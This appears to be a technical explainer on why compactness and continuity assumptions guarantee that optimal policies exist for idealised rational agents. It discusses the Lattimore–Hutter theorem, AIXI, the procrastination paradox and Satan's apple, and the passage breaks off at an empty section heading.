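# Compactness assumptions in the theory of rational agents, and what fails without them

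## What is compactness, and where does it enter theorems about agents?

Compactness is a property of mathematical spaces that gives an infinite set some of the convenient behaviour of a finite one. The theory of rational agents, which is shared by economics, statistics and computer science, studies idealised agents that choose their actions to get the best expected outcome. Its theorems have conclusions such as "a best plan exists", "the agent's beliefs settle on the truth" or "agents who predict one another can all be right". The proofs usually need some space to be compact, whether a space of actions, of plans or of probability distributions. Often the word "compact" never appears, because an assumption such as "finitely many actions" or "bounded reward" already supplies the compactness.

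In *Compactness and Compactification*, Terence Tao describes compact spaces as "almost finite". On a finite set, every function is bounded and has a maximum, and every sequence has a constant subsequence. All three facts fail on every infinite set. But on some infinite sets, such as the interval [0, 1], every continuous function is bounded and has a maximum, and every sequence has a convergent subsequence. These weaker properties fail on other infinite sets, such as the real line.

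### Agents, environments and priors

At each step, an agent in this theory picks an action from a set $A$ and receives an observation from a set $O$. The resulting sequence of actions and observations, which may be finite or infinite, is its history. A policy assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to each finite history. An environment gives the probability of each next observation after each history and action. A policy and an environment together determine a probability distribution over infinite histories, and the value of the policy is the expected utility under that distribution.

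*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a tutorial, illustrates this with a bird that faces three levers. The actions are the levers, the observations are "seeds" and "no seeds", and the environment is the hidden mechanism that sets the odds of seeds. These odds may depend on the past, so a lever could give seeds reliably only when the bird stepped on a different one last time.

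An agent that does not know its environment starts from a hypothesis class, the set of environments it considers. A Bayesian agent puts a prior, or probability distribution, on that class. The same tutorial uses two environments as an example. In HeavenHell, going left at the first step leads to heaven forever and going right leads to hell forever, and the second environment is its mirror image. An agent that assigns probability 0.4 to HeavenHell and 0.6 to the mirror image in effect faces one known environment, a mixture in which going left leads to heaven with probability 0.4. A worst-case agent instead holds a set of probability distributions or environments and ranks policies by their lowest expected utility over the set. Infra-Bayesianism, the tutorial's eventual subject, is a theory of such worst-case agents.

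### Why a continuous function on a compact space has a maximum

Take a metric space, that is, a set with a distance between its points. It is compact when every sequence in it has a subsequence converging to a point of the space. Topologists have a more general definition in terms of open covers, and for metric spaces the two agree. (Compactness in logic, where a set of axioms is satisfiable if every finite part of it is, is a related but separate notion, and nLab's *compact space* traces the link to the closed-set form of the topological definition.)

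Agent theorists want compactness because of the extreme value theorem. Let $f$ be a continuous real-valued function on a non-empty compact space $X$, and let $M$ be its supremum, the least upper bound of its values, or $+\infty$ if they have no bound. Choose points $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ with $f(x_n) \to M$. Some subsequence converges to a point $x$ of $X$ because $X$ is compact. The values of $f$ along that subsequence converge to $f(x)$ because $f$ is continuous, and they also converge to $M$. So $f(x) = M$, which means that $M$ is finite and $f$ attains it. If $X$ is the set of policies and $f$ gives the value of each policy, then a best policy exists.

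The proof uses only half of continuity, called upper semicontinuity. A function is upper semicontinuous if its value at the limit of a sequence is at least the limit superior of its values along the sequence. The argument then gives $f(x) \ge M$, and $f(x) \le M$ holds by definition. On [0, 1], the function equal to $x$ below 1 and to 0 at 1 is not upper semicontinuous and has no maximum. Raising its value at 1 to 1, or to 50, makes it upper semicontinuous and gives it a maximum. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses an equivalent definition, that for every number $y$ the set of points where $f < y$ is open. An agent that minimises a cost needs the mirror image, lower semicontinuity.

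Upper semicontinuous payoffs arise when an agent either reaches a goal or does not. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) treats the search for a mathematical proof as such a problem, with payoff 1 inside a goal set of states and 0 outside. This payoff jumps, so it is not continuous, but it is upper semicontinuous if the goal set is closed. If the state and action spaces are compact and the transitions are continuous, upper semicontinuity carries over from each step to the one before, so the agent has a best action in every state for every finite horizon.

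An agent has no optimal policy if none of its policies attains the supremum of their values. *Reconciling Discrete-Time Mixed Policies and Continuous-Time Relaxed Controls in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that showing an optimal value is finite is relatively straightforward, but showing that anything attains it is usually much harder. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the assumption that the state and action spaces are compact exactly where it requires an optimal policy to exist. In its worked example, states lie in $[-C_x, C_x]$ and actions in $[-C_a, C_a]$, for positive constants $C_x$ and $C_a$. These bounds appear to reflect physical limits, and they also make both spaces compact.

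Compactness has another use, which matters more for agents that are unsure of their environment. Suppose the payoff $f(a, b)$ depends continuously on an action $a$ and a parameter $b$ of the environment. If both range over compact spaces, the best attainable payoff $\max_a f(a, b)$ is continuous in $b$. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) proves this for compact Polish spaces and extends it to minima of maxima. Without compactness, continuity can fail. Let $a$ be any positive integer, let $b$ lie in [0, 1], and let the payoff be the smaller of 1 and $ab$. For every $b > 0$, the agent can get 1 by choosing $a$ large enough, but at $b = 0$ every action gives 0. An arbitrarily small error about $b$ can therefore make the agent wrong by 1 about the best attainable payoff.

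### Three ways to lack compactness

The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … lies in the half-open interval (0, 1] but converges to 0, which is outside the interval. The continuous function $1 - x$ has supremum 1 on this interval but no maximum.

A set can fail to be compact because its points run off to infinity. The integers are closed in the real line, but the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has no convergent subsequence because any two of its terms are at least 1 apart. An agent that may name any positive integer $n$ and receives $1 - 1/n$ has no best choice, because any larger integer would give it more.

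The map $x \mapsto 1/x$ turns one of these failures into the other. It sends (0, 1] to the half-line from 1 upwards, and the missing endpoint becomes infinity. *Convergence of probability measures and limit theorems* (Pain, 2026) illustrates the general point with the real line. Under the usual distance the line is complete, meaning that every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. If distance is instead measured by $|\arctan x - \arctan y|$, the same sequences converge but the line is no longer complete. Whether a point is "missing" or "at infinity" therefore depends on how distance is measured, whereas compactness is the same under any two distances that give the same convergent sequences.

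A set can also fail to be compact because it extends in infinitely many directions. The set of infinite sequences of real numbers whose squares sum to at most 1 is the unit ball of an infinite-dimensional space. It is closed and bounded, which would make it compact in ordinary $n$-dimensional space (the Heine–Borel theorem). But the ball contains the sequences $e_n$, with 1 in place $n$ and 0 elsewhere, and any two of these are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so no subsequence of them converges. The continuous function $\sum_n (1 - 1/n)\,x_n^2$ has supremum 1 on the ball but does not attain it.

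Neither the ball nor the integers are totally bounded. A metric space is totally bounded if, for every radius, finitely many balls of that radius cover it. Pain proves that a metric space is compact exactly when it is complete and totally bounded. Checking those two conditions separately is often the quickest way to find out why a space is not compact.

### Histories and policies

A policy has one coordinate for each finite history, so it has infinitely many coordinates. The set of policies may therefore not be compact, since even the closed unit ball of an infinite-dimensional normed space is not compact in the norm topology. Whether the set of policies is compact depends on which policies count as close.

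*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines the distance between two policies as $e^{-T}$, where $T$ is the first time step at which they differ, so policies are close if they agree for a long time. Suppose there are two actions and two observations. A deterministic policy then fixes one action for the first step and one for each of the four histories that can follow, so there are $2^5 = 32$ ways to behave over two steps. Over three steps there are $2^{21}$, about two million. The number grows quickly but is finite for every horizon, so the space of policies is totally bounded. This holds even though rewards in the paper's model can take any value in [0, 1], because each reward is a fixed function of the history and the action, so only finitely many histories of a given length can occur.

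Repeated choice of subsequences gives the same conclusion directly. We list the finite histories as $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ and take any sequence of policies. Only finitely many actions are available at $h_1$, so infinitely many of the policies prescribe the same one. These form a subsequence, which has a further subsequence that agrees at $h_2$, and we repeat this for each later history. We then form a diagonal sequence by taking its $k$-th term from the $k$-th subsequence, with each term later in the original sequence than the one before. From its $k$-th term on, the diagonal sequence prescribes a constant action at $h_k$. These constant actions define a policy, and the diagonal sequence converges to it.

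This is Tychonoff's theorem for a countable product. In general, any product of compact spaces is compact in the product topology, where a sequence converges when each coordinate converges separately. For policies that randomise, the coordinates are probability distributions over $A$. When $A$ is finite, these distributions form a simplex, which is a closed and bounded subset of Euclidean space, so each coordinate space is compact, and *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses Tychonoff's theorem to conclude that the set of policies is compact. When $O$ is finite too, the same argument shows that the set of infinite histories is compact, with time steps as coordinates. It also shows that even the largest possible hypothesis class, the set of all environments, is compact, with one distribution over $O$ as the coordinate for each pair of a history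 and an action.

If the action set $A$ is the integers, the argument fails at the start. The policies "begin with action $n$", for $n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, all differ at the first step, so no two of them are close. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that without finiteness they would have to use policies within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* notes that whether the set of policies is compact depends on the topology. Suppose two policies count as close only if they nearly agree at every history at once. Let $\pi_n$ prescribe action 0 everywhere except at $h_n$, where it prescribes action 1. Any two of these policies are as far apart as policies can be, just like the points $e_n$ of the unit ball. In the product topology, the same policies converge to "always 0". A looser notion of closeness makes more sequences converge but leaves fewer functions continuous.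 An existence theorem needs convergent subsequences and a continuous value function under the *same* notion of closeness, so proving compactness alone is not enough.

Discounting usually makes the value continuous. Suppose payoffs lie in [0, 1] and the payoff at step $t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Two policies that agree for the first $T$ steps differ in value by at most the total weight of the later steps, which is $\gamma^T$. Policies that are close in the product topology are therefore close in value. Lattimore and Hutter use a weaker condition, that the expected discounted future reward tends to zero as time passes. Summable discount weights guarantee this condition in every environment that meets their other assumptions.

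### Probability distributions and escaping mass

A sequence of probability distributions converges weakly when the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges. Weak convergence takes into account how close points are to each other. For example, the distributions that put all their mass on $1/n$ converge weakly to the distribution that puts all its mass on 0, although each distribution in the sequence gives the point 0 probability zero.

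If a metric space $K$ is compact, so is the space of probability distributions on $K$ under weak convergence. Pain proves this, again, by repeatedly choosing subsequences. Because $K$ is compact, some countable list of continuous functions approximates every continuous function on $K$ as closely as one likes. For any sequence of distributions, the expectations of each listed function lie in a bounded interval, so they all converge along a diagonal subsequence. The approximation extends this convergence to every continuous function, and by the Riesz representation theorem the limiting expectations are those of a probability distribution. The same result then applies to distributions over distributions, for as many levels as the theory needs. With finite $A$ and $O$, the distributions over infinite histories form a compact space, and so do the priors over environments.

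Theorems can assume compactness without naming it, for example by requiring a "closed set of priors". Over a compact space, the set of all priors is compact, and therefore so is every closed subset of it. A theorem about worst-case agents then only has to assume that the set of priors is closed. Over the integers, this is not enough. The set of all probability distributions on the integers is closed and convex, but it contains, for every $n$, the distribution that puts all its mass on $n$. No subsequence of these converges weakly, because for any fixed $k$ the probability of $k$ is 0 once $n$ exceeds $k$, so a limit would give every integer probability 0 and have total mass 0 instead of 1. Assuming a finite action set also brings in compactness, though authors tend to present it as a convenience. Lattimore and Hutter assume it for "clean results", and the infra-Bayesian tutorial assumes it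 "for simplicity". Those are fair descriptions of their purposes, but the assumption also prevents the space of policies from failing to be compact in any of the ways described above.

Tightness prevents mass from escaping. A family of distributions is tight when, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, one compact set holds all but at most $\varepsilon$ of the probability under every member. By Prokhorov's theorem, every sequence from a tight family has a subsequence that converges weakly to a probability distribution, though the limit may lie outside the family. The converse holds on Polish spaces, which are separable (some countable set has points arbitrarily close to every point) and have a topology that comes from a complete metric. The integers and the real line are Polish but not compact. The converse fails on the rational numbers, which are not Polish. *On Prokhorov spaces* cites this result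 of Preiss.

Any single probability distribution on a Polish space is tight. Take a countable dense set of points. For each $k$, the balls of radius $1/k$ around these points cover the space, so finitely many of them hold all but $\varepsilon/2^k$ of the probability. The points that lie in the chosen balls for every $k$ form a totally bounded set. Its closure is compact, and at most $\varepsilon$ of the probability lies outside it. For example, if each positive integer $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$, the set $\{1, \ldots, N\}$ holds all but $2^{-N}$ of the probability. But a family of distributions need not be tight. If the family contains, for each $n$, the distribution with all its mass on $n$, no compact set works for the whole family, because a compact set of integers is finite and some of these distributions lie wholly outside it.

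A single prior on a Polish space is therefore automatically tight, so a Bayesian agent doesn't need to assume tightness, whereas a worst-case agent has to assume or prove that its set of distributions is tight. The Bayesian's advantage is limited, because choosing a policy also means choosing among distributions over histories, and these may not form a tight family. If the actions are the integers, for example, the policies "begin with action $n$" produce a family that is not tight, whatever the prior.

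Summable discounting also gives tightness when the discount factor $\gamma < 1$ is fixed. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over time steps, and the first $T$ steps hold all but $\gamma^T$ of the weight. Theorems about learning often let $\gamma$ tend to 1, so that the agent has time to explore before most of the payoff arrives. The resulting family of distributions is not tight, because for any fixed $T$ the weight on the first $T$ steps, $1 - \gamma^T$, tends to 0.

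### What "open-ended" means

An environment is open-ended when no compact set fixed in advance contains all the actions, observations, payoffs or hypotheses that may matter. An environment can last forever without being open-ended. For example, if an agent presses one of two buttons and sees one of two lights at each step, its space of histories is compact even over infinitely many steps. An environment is open-ended if the agent can write a text of any length in a single step, if its payoffs have no upper bound, or if its hypotheses include a rate that could be any positive number.

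One way to handle a non-compact space is to add the missing points. Tao describes how adding the endpoints $+\infty$ and $-\infty$ makes the real line compact, and a single extra point does the same for the positive integers. In the game that pays $1 - 1/n$ for naming $n$, the enlarged space has a best action, $\infty$, which pays 1. But the agent can't name $\infty$, so the maximum belongs to a different game unless the added point represents something the agent can do.

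## Does a best policy exist when the future has no end?

An agent with finitely many actions and observations still has infinitely many policies if it acts forever. Whether one of them is best depends on how much the distant future can matter. In 2011 Lattimore and Hutter proved that a best policy exists under a condition on late rewards, but their first version of the condition was slightly too weak. The cases that version wrongly includes resemble two puzzles about agents with infinitely many choices, the procrastination paradox and Satan's apple.

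### The existence theorem

In Lattimore and Hutter's model, every reward $r_t$ lies in [0, 1], and the agent gives the reward at step $t$ a weight $d_t$ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{t} d_t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_t].$$

The weights may have an infinite sum, and may even all equal 1, which means no discounting. Let $R_T(\pi)$ be the part of $\pi$'s value that comes from step $T$ onwards. Assumption 7 of the 2011 paper requires $R_T(\pi)$ to tend to 0 as $T$ grows, for every policy $\pi$.

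The proof first shows that the space of policies is compact, where policies are close if they agree for a long time. The previous section explained why this space is totally bounded, so we only need to show that it is complete. Take a sequence of policies in which $\pi_i$ agrees with all later ones for the first $i$ steps. Let $\pi$ act at each step $t$ as $\pi_t$ does. Then $\pi_i$ agrees with $\pi$ for the first $i$ steps, so the sequence converges to $\pi$.

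The next step is to show that the value is continuous. If $\pi$ and $\pi'$ agree at every step before $T$, they have the same expected rewards before $T$, and so

$$V(\pi) - V(\pi') = R_T(\pi) - R_T(\pi').$$

Neither remaining value is negative, so the two policies differ in value by at most the larger remaining value. If remaining values become small over time, policies that agree for long enough are close in value. The extreme value theorem then implies that a best policy exists.

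When the weights have a finite sum, $R_T(\pi)$ is at most $\sum_{t \ge T} d_t$, which tends to 0 and is the same for every policy. Lattimore and Hutter note that hyperbolic discounting, with weights such as $1/(1+\kappa t)$, is the only common kind whose weights have an infinite sum.

AIXI, Hutter's idealised universal agent, depends on this theorem. It is a Bayesian agent whose hypothesis class contains every environment that a program can approximate from below, with more prior weight on simpler environments. Averaging over the prior gives a single mixture environment. AIXI is defined as an optimal policy for that mixture, so it exists only if such a policy does. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, derive its existence from summable discounting, bounded rewards and finite sets of actions and percepts (a percept is an observation together with a reward). The enormous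 hypothesis class causes no difficulty here, because the mixture is a single environment.

A best policy can exist and still be hard to find. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not limit computable, so no program can keep revising its guesses about AIXI's actions such that its guess for each action eventually settles on the right one. Part of the difficulty is telling whether two actions have exactly the same value. They show that a limit-computable version exists if the agent may choose any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

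### When waiting is always better

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment with two actions, 0 and 1, and no discounting. If the agent first takes action 1 at step $t$, it receives a reward of $1 - 1/t$ at that step, and all other rewards are 0. The agent should take action 1 at some point, but it would always earn more by doing so one step later, so no policy attains the supremum value of 1.

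This environment satisfies Assumption 7. A policy that first takes action 1 at step $s$ has remaining value $1 - 1/s$ up to step $s$ and 0 afterwards, and a policy that never takes it has remaining value 0 at every step. The other assumptions hold too, so the 2011 theorem is false as written. Lattimore and Hutter used almost the same environment in that paper, with rewards 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, but they analysed it only for agents that discount.

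The error in the 2011 proof is in the continuity step, which holds two policies fixed as $T$ grows. A proof of continuity has to let the second policy change as $T$ grows, because although each policy's remaining value eventually reaches 0, at any given time some policy has nearly 1 still to come. For example, the policy "wait until step $s$" agrees with "wait forever" at every step before $s$, but at step $s$ all its value is still to come.

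The journal version does not have this gap. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, the manuscript of that article, assume instead that

$$\sup_\pi R_T(\pi) \to 0 \quad \text{as } T \to \infty,$$

so that remaining value vanishes uniformly over all policies. In Wyeth and Hutter's environment this supremum is 1 at every step, which rules the environment out. Leike and Hutter cite the corrected theorem, and summable discounting satisfies either version of the assumption.

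The new assumption must hold whenever $V$ is finite and continuous. The value collected before step $T$ is a continuous function of the policy, and it increases to $V(\pi)$ as $T$ grows. By Dini's theorem, an increasing sequence of continuous functions on a compact space converges uniformly if its limit is continuous. The value remaining from step $T$ onward therefore converges to zero uniformly over policies.

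Under the old assumption, even a nearly optimal policy may not exist. Suppose an agent that first takes action 1 at step $t$ receives a reward of 1 at each of the next $t$ steps and nothing after that. Every policy's remaining value still reaches 0. But waiting until step $t$ yields a total reward of $t$, so no policy comes within any finite distance of the supremum.

Discounting makes it worthwhile to stop waiting. In Lattimore and Hutter's version, an agent that waits $t$ steps gets a reward of $(t+1)/(t+2)$, which is worth $\gamma^t(t+1)/(t+2)$ at the start. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the values for $t = 0, 1, 2, 3$ are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832, so it is best to wait two steps. In general, one more step of waiting multiplies the value by

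$$\gamma\,\frac{(t+2)^2}{(t+1)(t+3)},$$

which exceeds 1 exactly when $(t+2)^2 < 1/(1-\gamma)$. The best wait therefore grows roughly like $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Best number of steps to wait | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.6075 |
| 0.99 | 8 or 9 | 0.830 |
| 0.9999 | 98 or 99 | 0.980 |

As $\gamma$ tends to 1, the optimal value tends to 1 and the best policies converge to "wait forever", which earns nothing.

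An agent can also wait forever even when a best plan exists at every step. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that cares only about the current step and the next one. At first it can take a reward of 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it plans to wait once. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. The same happens at every later step, so it never collects anything. They prove that an agent's plans stay consistent in every environment exactly when the weights it later gives to rewards are a rescaled copy of its original ones, as they are under geometric discounting.

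### Continuous utility functions

Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility function $u$ on whole histories and require $u$ to be continuous. Continuity at an infinite history $\omega$ means that the highest and lowest utilities among all continuations of its first $n$ steps both converge to $u(\omega)$ as $n$ grows. The waiting game violates this condition at the history 0, 0, 0, …, which has utility 0, because any finite run of 0s has continuations with utility close to 1.

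Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI then maximises expected utility, and a best policy exists because the space of histories is compact and $u$ is continuous. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop producing percepts after finitely many steps, so on one interpretation $u$ must also assign utilities to histories that end. (The other interpretation uses credal sets, which a later section covers.) The formula for continuity extends to these histories, but the topology that Wyeth and Hutter attach to it does not work, because the only open set containing the empty history is the whole space and so every continuous real-valued function is constant. Padding each finished history with an endless run of a special "end" symbol fixes this. The finished and infinite histories together then form a compact space, and the formula describes continuity on it.

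A continuous function on a compact space is uniformly continuous. So for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a step $T$ such that any two histories that agree up to $T$ differ in utility by at most $\varepsilon$. Two policies that agree up to $T$ therefore also differ in value by at most $\varepsilon$. A continuous utility function need not be a discounted sum, but as with a discounted sum, events after $T$ can change the utility by at most $\varepsilon$.

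### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2013 how such an agent might put the task off forever. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a simple version. At each step the agent can press the button or do nothing, in which case it faces the same choice at the next step. It reasons that its next self will either press the button or have found an argument that a press will come later anyway. It concludes that the button will be pressed in either case, so it does nothing now. Every later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

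This problem has many optimal policies, since pressing at any step fully achieves the goal. But the policies "press at step $n$" converge to "never press", which has utility 0. Without continuity, a limit of optimal policies can have the lowest utility of any policy.

The agent fails because it trusts its successors too much. Fallenstein and Soares study agents that depart from a default action only when they can prove that the alternative is at least as good. In the button problem, the default is to press. To justify waiting, the agent needs an axiom that whatever its successor proves is true. If the agent and its successor use the same formal theory, this axiom makes the theory inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If the agent uses standard set theory without the axiom, it can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. But it also can't justify harmless changes to its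 own program, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found an intermediate option, an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves that the next is sound, meaning that the next proves only truths. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (2013) points out that these theories are consistent but unsound. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says the same of agents that trust their future selves without reason. The compactness theorem helps explain how a theory can be consistent but unsound. An example is the list of statements "someone presses the button at some step", "nobody presses it at step 1", "nobody presses it at step 2" and so on. Any finite number of them are true together in some history, so by the theorem the whole list is consistent. But no history with steps numbered 1, 2, 3, … makes all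 of them true.

Discounting removes the false belief. Let $v_n$ be the value that the agent at step $n$ expects, and suppose that nobody ever presses the button. Without discounting, the expectations only have to satisfy $v_n = v_{n+1}$, so the agent can be certain at every step that a press will come. With a discount factor $\gamma < 1$, they must satisfy $v_n = \gamma v_{n+1}$, so $v_n$ grows like $\gamma^{-n}$ unless it is 0. If utility is bounded, $v_n$ cannot grow forever, so the only consistent expectation is the true value, 0.

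Fallenstein and Soares use a related fact in a partial solution. With summable discounting, everything after step $T$ is worth at most $\sum_{t>T}\gamma_t$. If the utilities and discount factors are computable, the claim that one action is at least as good as another then reduces to a list of finite calculations, one for each pair of horizons. There is an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which can prove that any claim of this form provable in the next is true. An agent that uses these theories can justify rewriting itself any number of times.

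The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reconstructs the paradox for an infinite line of agents, using probabilities instead of formal proofs. Each agent must press the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1, and otherwise may choose freely. The only consistent beliefs assign, for every step, probability 1 to a press at that step or later, yet these beliefs are compatible with nobody ever pressing. The post credits Benja Fallenstein with the suggestion to allow only utility functions that are continuous in the actions, so that sufficiently late actions have little effect on utility.

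### Satan's apple

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives an example in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden, and staying matters more to her than any amount of apple. Satan points out that, whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1, because it gives her more apple and a single piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite number. The same holds for every other piece, so Eve takes them all and must leave the Garden.

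If piece $n$ is a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the apple, taking the first $n$ pieces gives Eve $1 - 2^{-n}$ of it. These choices converge to "take every piece", where her utility drops sharply. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* uses the phrase "discontinuity at infinity" and describes the general pattern as a sequence of choices converging to one whose utility is much lower than the limit of their utilities. In the terms used here, utility is not upper semicontinuous. The paper also shows that agents like Eve, whose preferences have no obvious flaw, are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the agent worse off.

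Suppose first that Eve has to choose all her pieces at once. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that she has no best choice, and that Satan's piece-by-piece argument is invalid. They compare her with someone choosing from finitely many outfits, where the green trousers go better than any other pair with every choice of the remaining clothes. Some outfit is best, and any outfit without the green trousers could be improved by switching to them, so the best outfit includes them. This argument requires that a best outfit exist, but not that the number of outfits be finite. The space of Eve's choices is compact, so if her utility were upper semicontinuous, a best set of pieces would exist and Satan's argument would be valid.

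### Binding, near-optimal policies and restricted utilities

If Eve decides about one piece at a time, it helps if she can bind herself, for example by committing to take the first million pieces and no more. There is still no best commitment, but there are many good ones. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that if she can't bind herself and is sure that her present choice won't influence her later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece. On their view, she then suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational.

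The binding has to be extremely reliable. If Eve has an independent chance of one in ten million of taking each later piece, she will take infinitely many with probability 1. Arntzenius and colleagues excuse a decision rule if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should not accept it.

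For agents that cannot commit to their future actions, Lattimore and Hutter offer another approach. They treat each time step as a separate player and look for a policy where, after any history, no player would gain by deviating alone. Such a policy exists under the uniform assumption. To prove this, they stop the rewards after $n$ steps, solve that finite game backwards from its end, and let $n$ grow. Because the space of policies is compact, some subsequence of the solutions converges, and because the value is continuous, the limit solves the infinite game.

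In Wyeth and Hutter's waiting game, no such policy exists. The player at step $t+1$ can secure $1 - 1/(t+1)$, so the player at step $t$ would rather wait. But if every player waits, they all get 0, and any player after the first would gain by acting. Eve's case does have a solution, but in it every player takes her piece.

An agent could also settle for a nearly optimal policy. In the waiting game, acting at any step after $1/\varepsilon$ gives a value within $\varepsilon$ of the supremum. Similarly, Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that someone who may choose any finite lifespan should "pick a large number" if utility has an upper bound. If utility grows in proportion to lifespan, they can only rank the choices, with two years better than one, three better than two, and so on.

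An agent can procrastinate forever even if every plan it makes is nearly optimal. After step $1/\varepsilon$, the plan "act at the next step" is always within $\varepsilon$ of the supremum, so an agent that makes a new plan at every step can choose this plan each time, never act, and receive nothing. One remedy is to act as soon as acting immediately is within $\varepsilon$ of the supremum.

The remaining option is to restrict the utility functions. Arntzenius and colleagues call a ban on problems with infinitely many options or unbounded utilities a "craven line of retreat", to be used only as a last resort. Continuity is a narrower restriction, but it also has a drawback. A commenter on the reflective-oracle post asks whether there is any $t$ for which a wonderful civilisation that lasted $t$ steps and then died would be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. If utility is continuous,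 such a $t$ must exist, because for any $\varepsilon$ there is a date after which even the end of the civilisation lowers utility by at most $\varepsilon$.

A best policy can exist even when utility is not continuous, because upper semicontinuity is enough. Suppose utility is 1 if the civilisation lasts forever and at most 1/2 if it ever ends. This utility jumps upwards at the limit, which upper semicontinuity allows. For each $T$, let $u_T$ be the highest utility still possible given the first $T$ steps. Its expected value depends on only finitely many steps of the policy, so it is continuous. As $T$ grows, these expected values decrease to the policy's true value. A decreasing limit of continuous functions is upper semicontinuous, so the true value attains its maximum on the compact space of policies. The same argument covers an agent whose rewards are never positive and who maximises their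 undiscounted sum.

The direction of the jump therefore separates goals of the form "this must never happen" from goals of the form "this must happen eventually". An agent minimising its chance of ever having an accident has a best policy, however far ahead it looks. An agent maximising its chance of eventually succeeding may not have one. Suppose it can make only one attempt, and an attempt at step $t$ succeeds with probability $1 - 1/t$. As in the waiting game, it can always improve its chance by waiting another step, but if it waits forever it never succeeds.

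## What if there are infinitely many actions, observations or states?

So far the agent has had finitely many actions and finitely many possible observations. Only the assumption about actions is hard to drop. An agent that can choose any positive integer $a$ and receives a payoff of $1 - 1/a$ has no best action. But an agent with two actions that might observe any integer at each step has a best policy, provided its rewards are bounded and its discount weights have a finite sum.

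Infinite action sets differ from infinite observation sets because the agent maximises over actions but averages over observations. After each history and action, the environment supplies a single probability distribution over observations. A single distribution on the integers is tight, meaning that some finite set holds all but an arbitrarily small share of its probability. No similar constraint applies to actions, so a maximising agent may always prefer a larger one.

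### Countably many observations

Let $A$ be finite and $O$ countable. Rewards lie in [0, 1], and the discount weights $d_t$ have a finite sum $D$. There are still only countably many finite histories, and a policy picks one of finitely many actions at each, so the diagonal argument works as before and the space of policies is compact in the product topology.

With infinitely many observations, the space of policies is no longer compact under Lattimore and Hutter's distance, which depends on the first step at which two policies differ. Let $\pi_n$ press button 1 if the first observation is $n$, and button 0 otherwise. Any two of these policies differ at the second step, so no subsequence converges in that distance. In the product topology, they converge to "always press 0". The value can be continuous in this coarser topology only if the disagreement after observation $n$ affects it less and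 less as $n$ grows, which happens because the probability of seeing $n$ tends to 0.

To prove continuity in general, we fix $\varepsilon > 0$ and choose $T$ so that the weights after step $T$ sum to at most $\varepsilon$. We then build a finite tree of histories that the agent is unlikely to leave by step $T$. For each first action, some finite set of observations has all but at most $\varepsilon/T$ of the probability. The tree contains each first action followed by each observation in its set. Since there are finitely many actions, this gives finitely many histories of length one. We extend each of them in the same way, up to length $T$. Under any policy, the chance of leaving the tree is at most $\varepsilon/T$ at each step, so it is at most $\varepsilon$ over the first $T$ steps.

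Now let $\pi_n$ converge to $\pi$. Because the tree is finite, $\pi_n$ agrees with $\pi$ on the whole tree once $n$ is large enough. The two policies then give every history in the tree the same probability, so at each step up to $T$ their expected rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Hence

$$|V(\pi_n) - V(\pi)| \le \varepsilon \sum_{t \le T} d_t + \varepsilon \le (D+1)\,\varepsilon.$$

The value is continuous on a compact space, so a best policy exists. This also holds when the environment is a Bayesian mixture over a hypothesis class of any size.

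The proof uses the finiteness of $A$ twice, to show that the policy space is compact and to keep the tree finite. If the actions are the integers and action $n$ always produces observation $n$, each action's distribution is tight, but no finite set of observations has high probability under every action.

### Uncountably many observations

If observations are real numbers, there are uncountably many histories and the diagonal argument fails. Suppose the first observation is uniform on [0, 1], and let policy $\pi_n$ press the button given by the observation's $n$th binary digit. Any two of these policies disagree with probability 1/2, so no subsequence converges at almost every observation.

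A best policy still exists when there are finitely many actions, but the proof has to choose a best action after each history separately and then check that the choices form a measurable function. This is the usual method for Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the current state and picks an action, and the state and action alone determine the distribution of the reward and the next state. A stationary policy looks only at the current state. Any environment in the earlier sections becomes a Markov decision process if we take the whole history as the state.

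### Compact sets of actions

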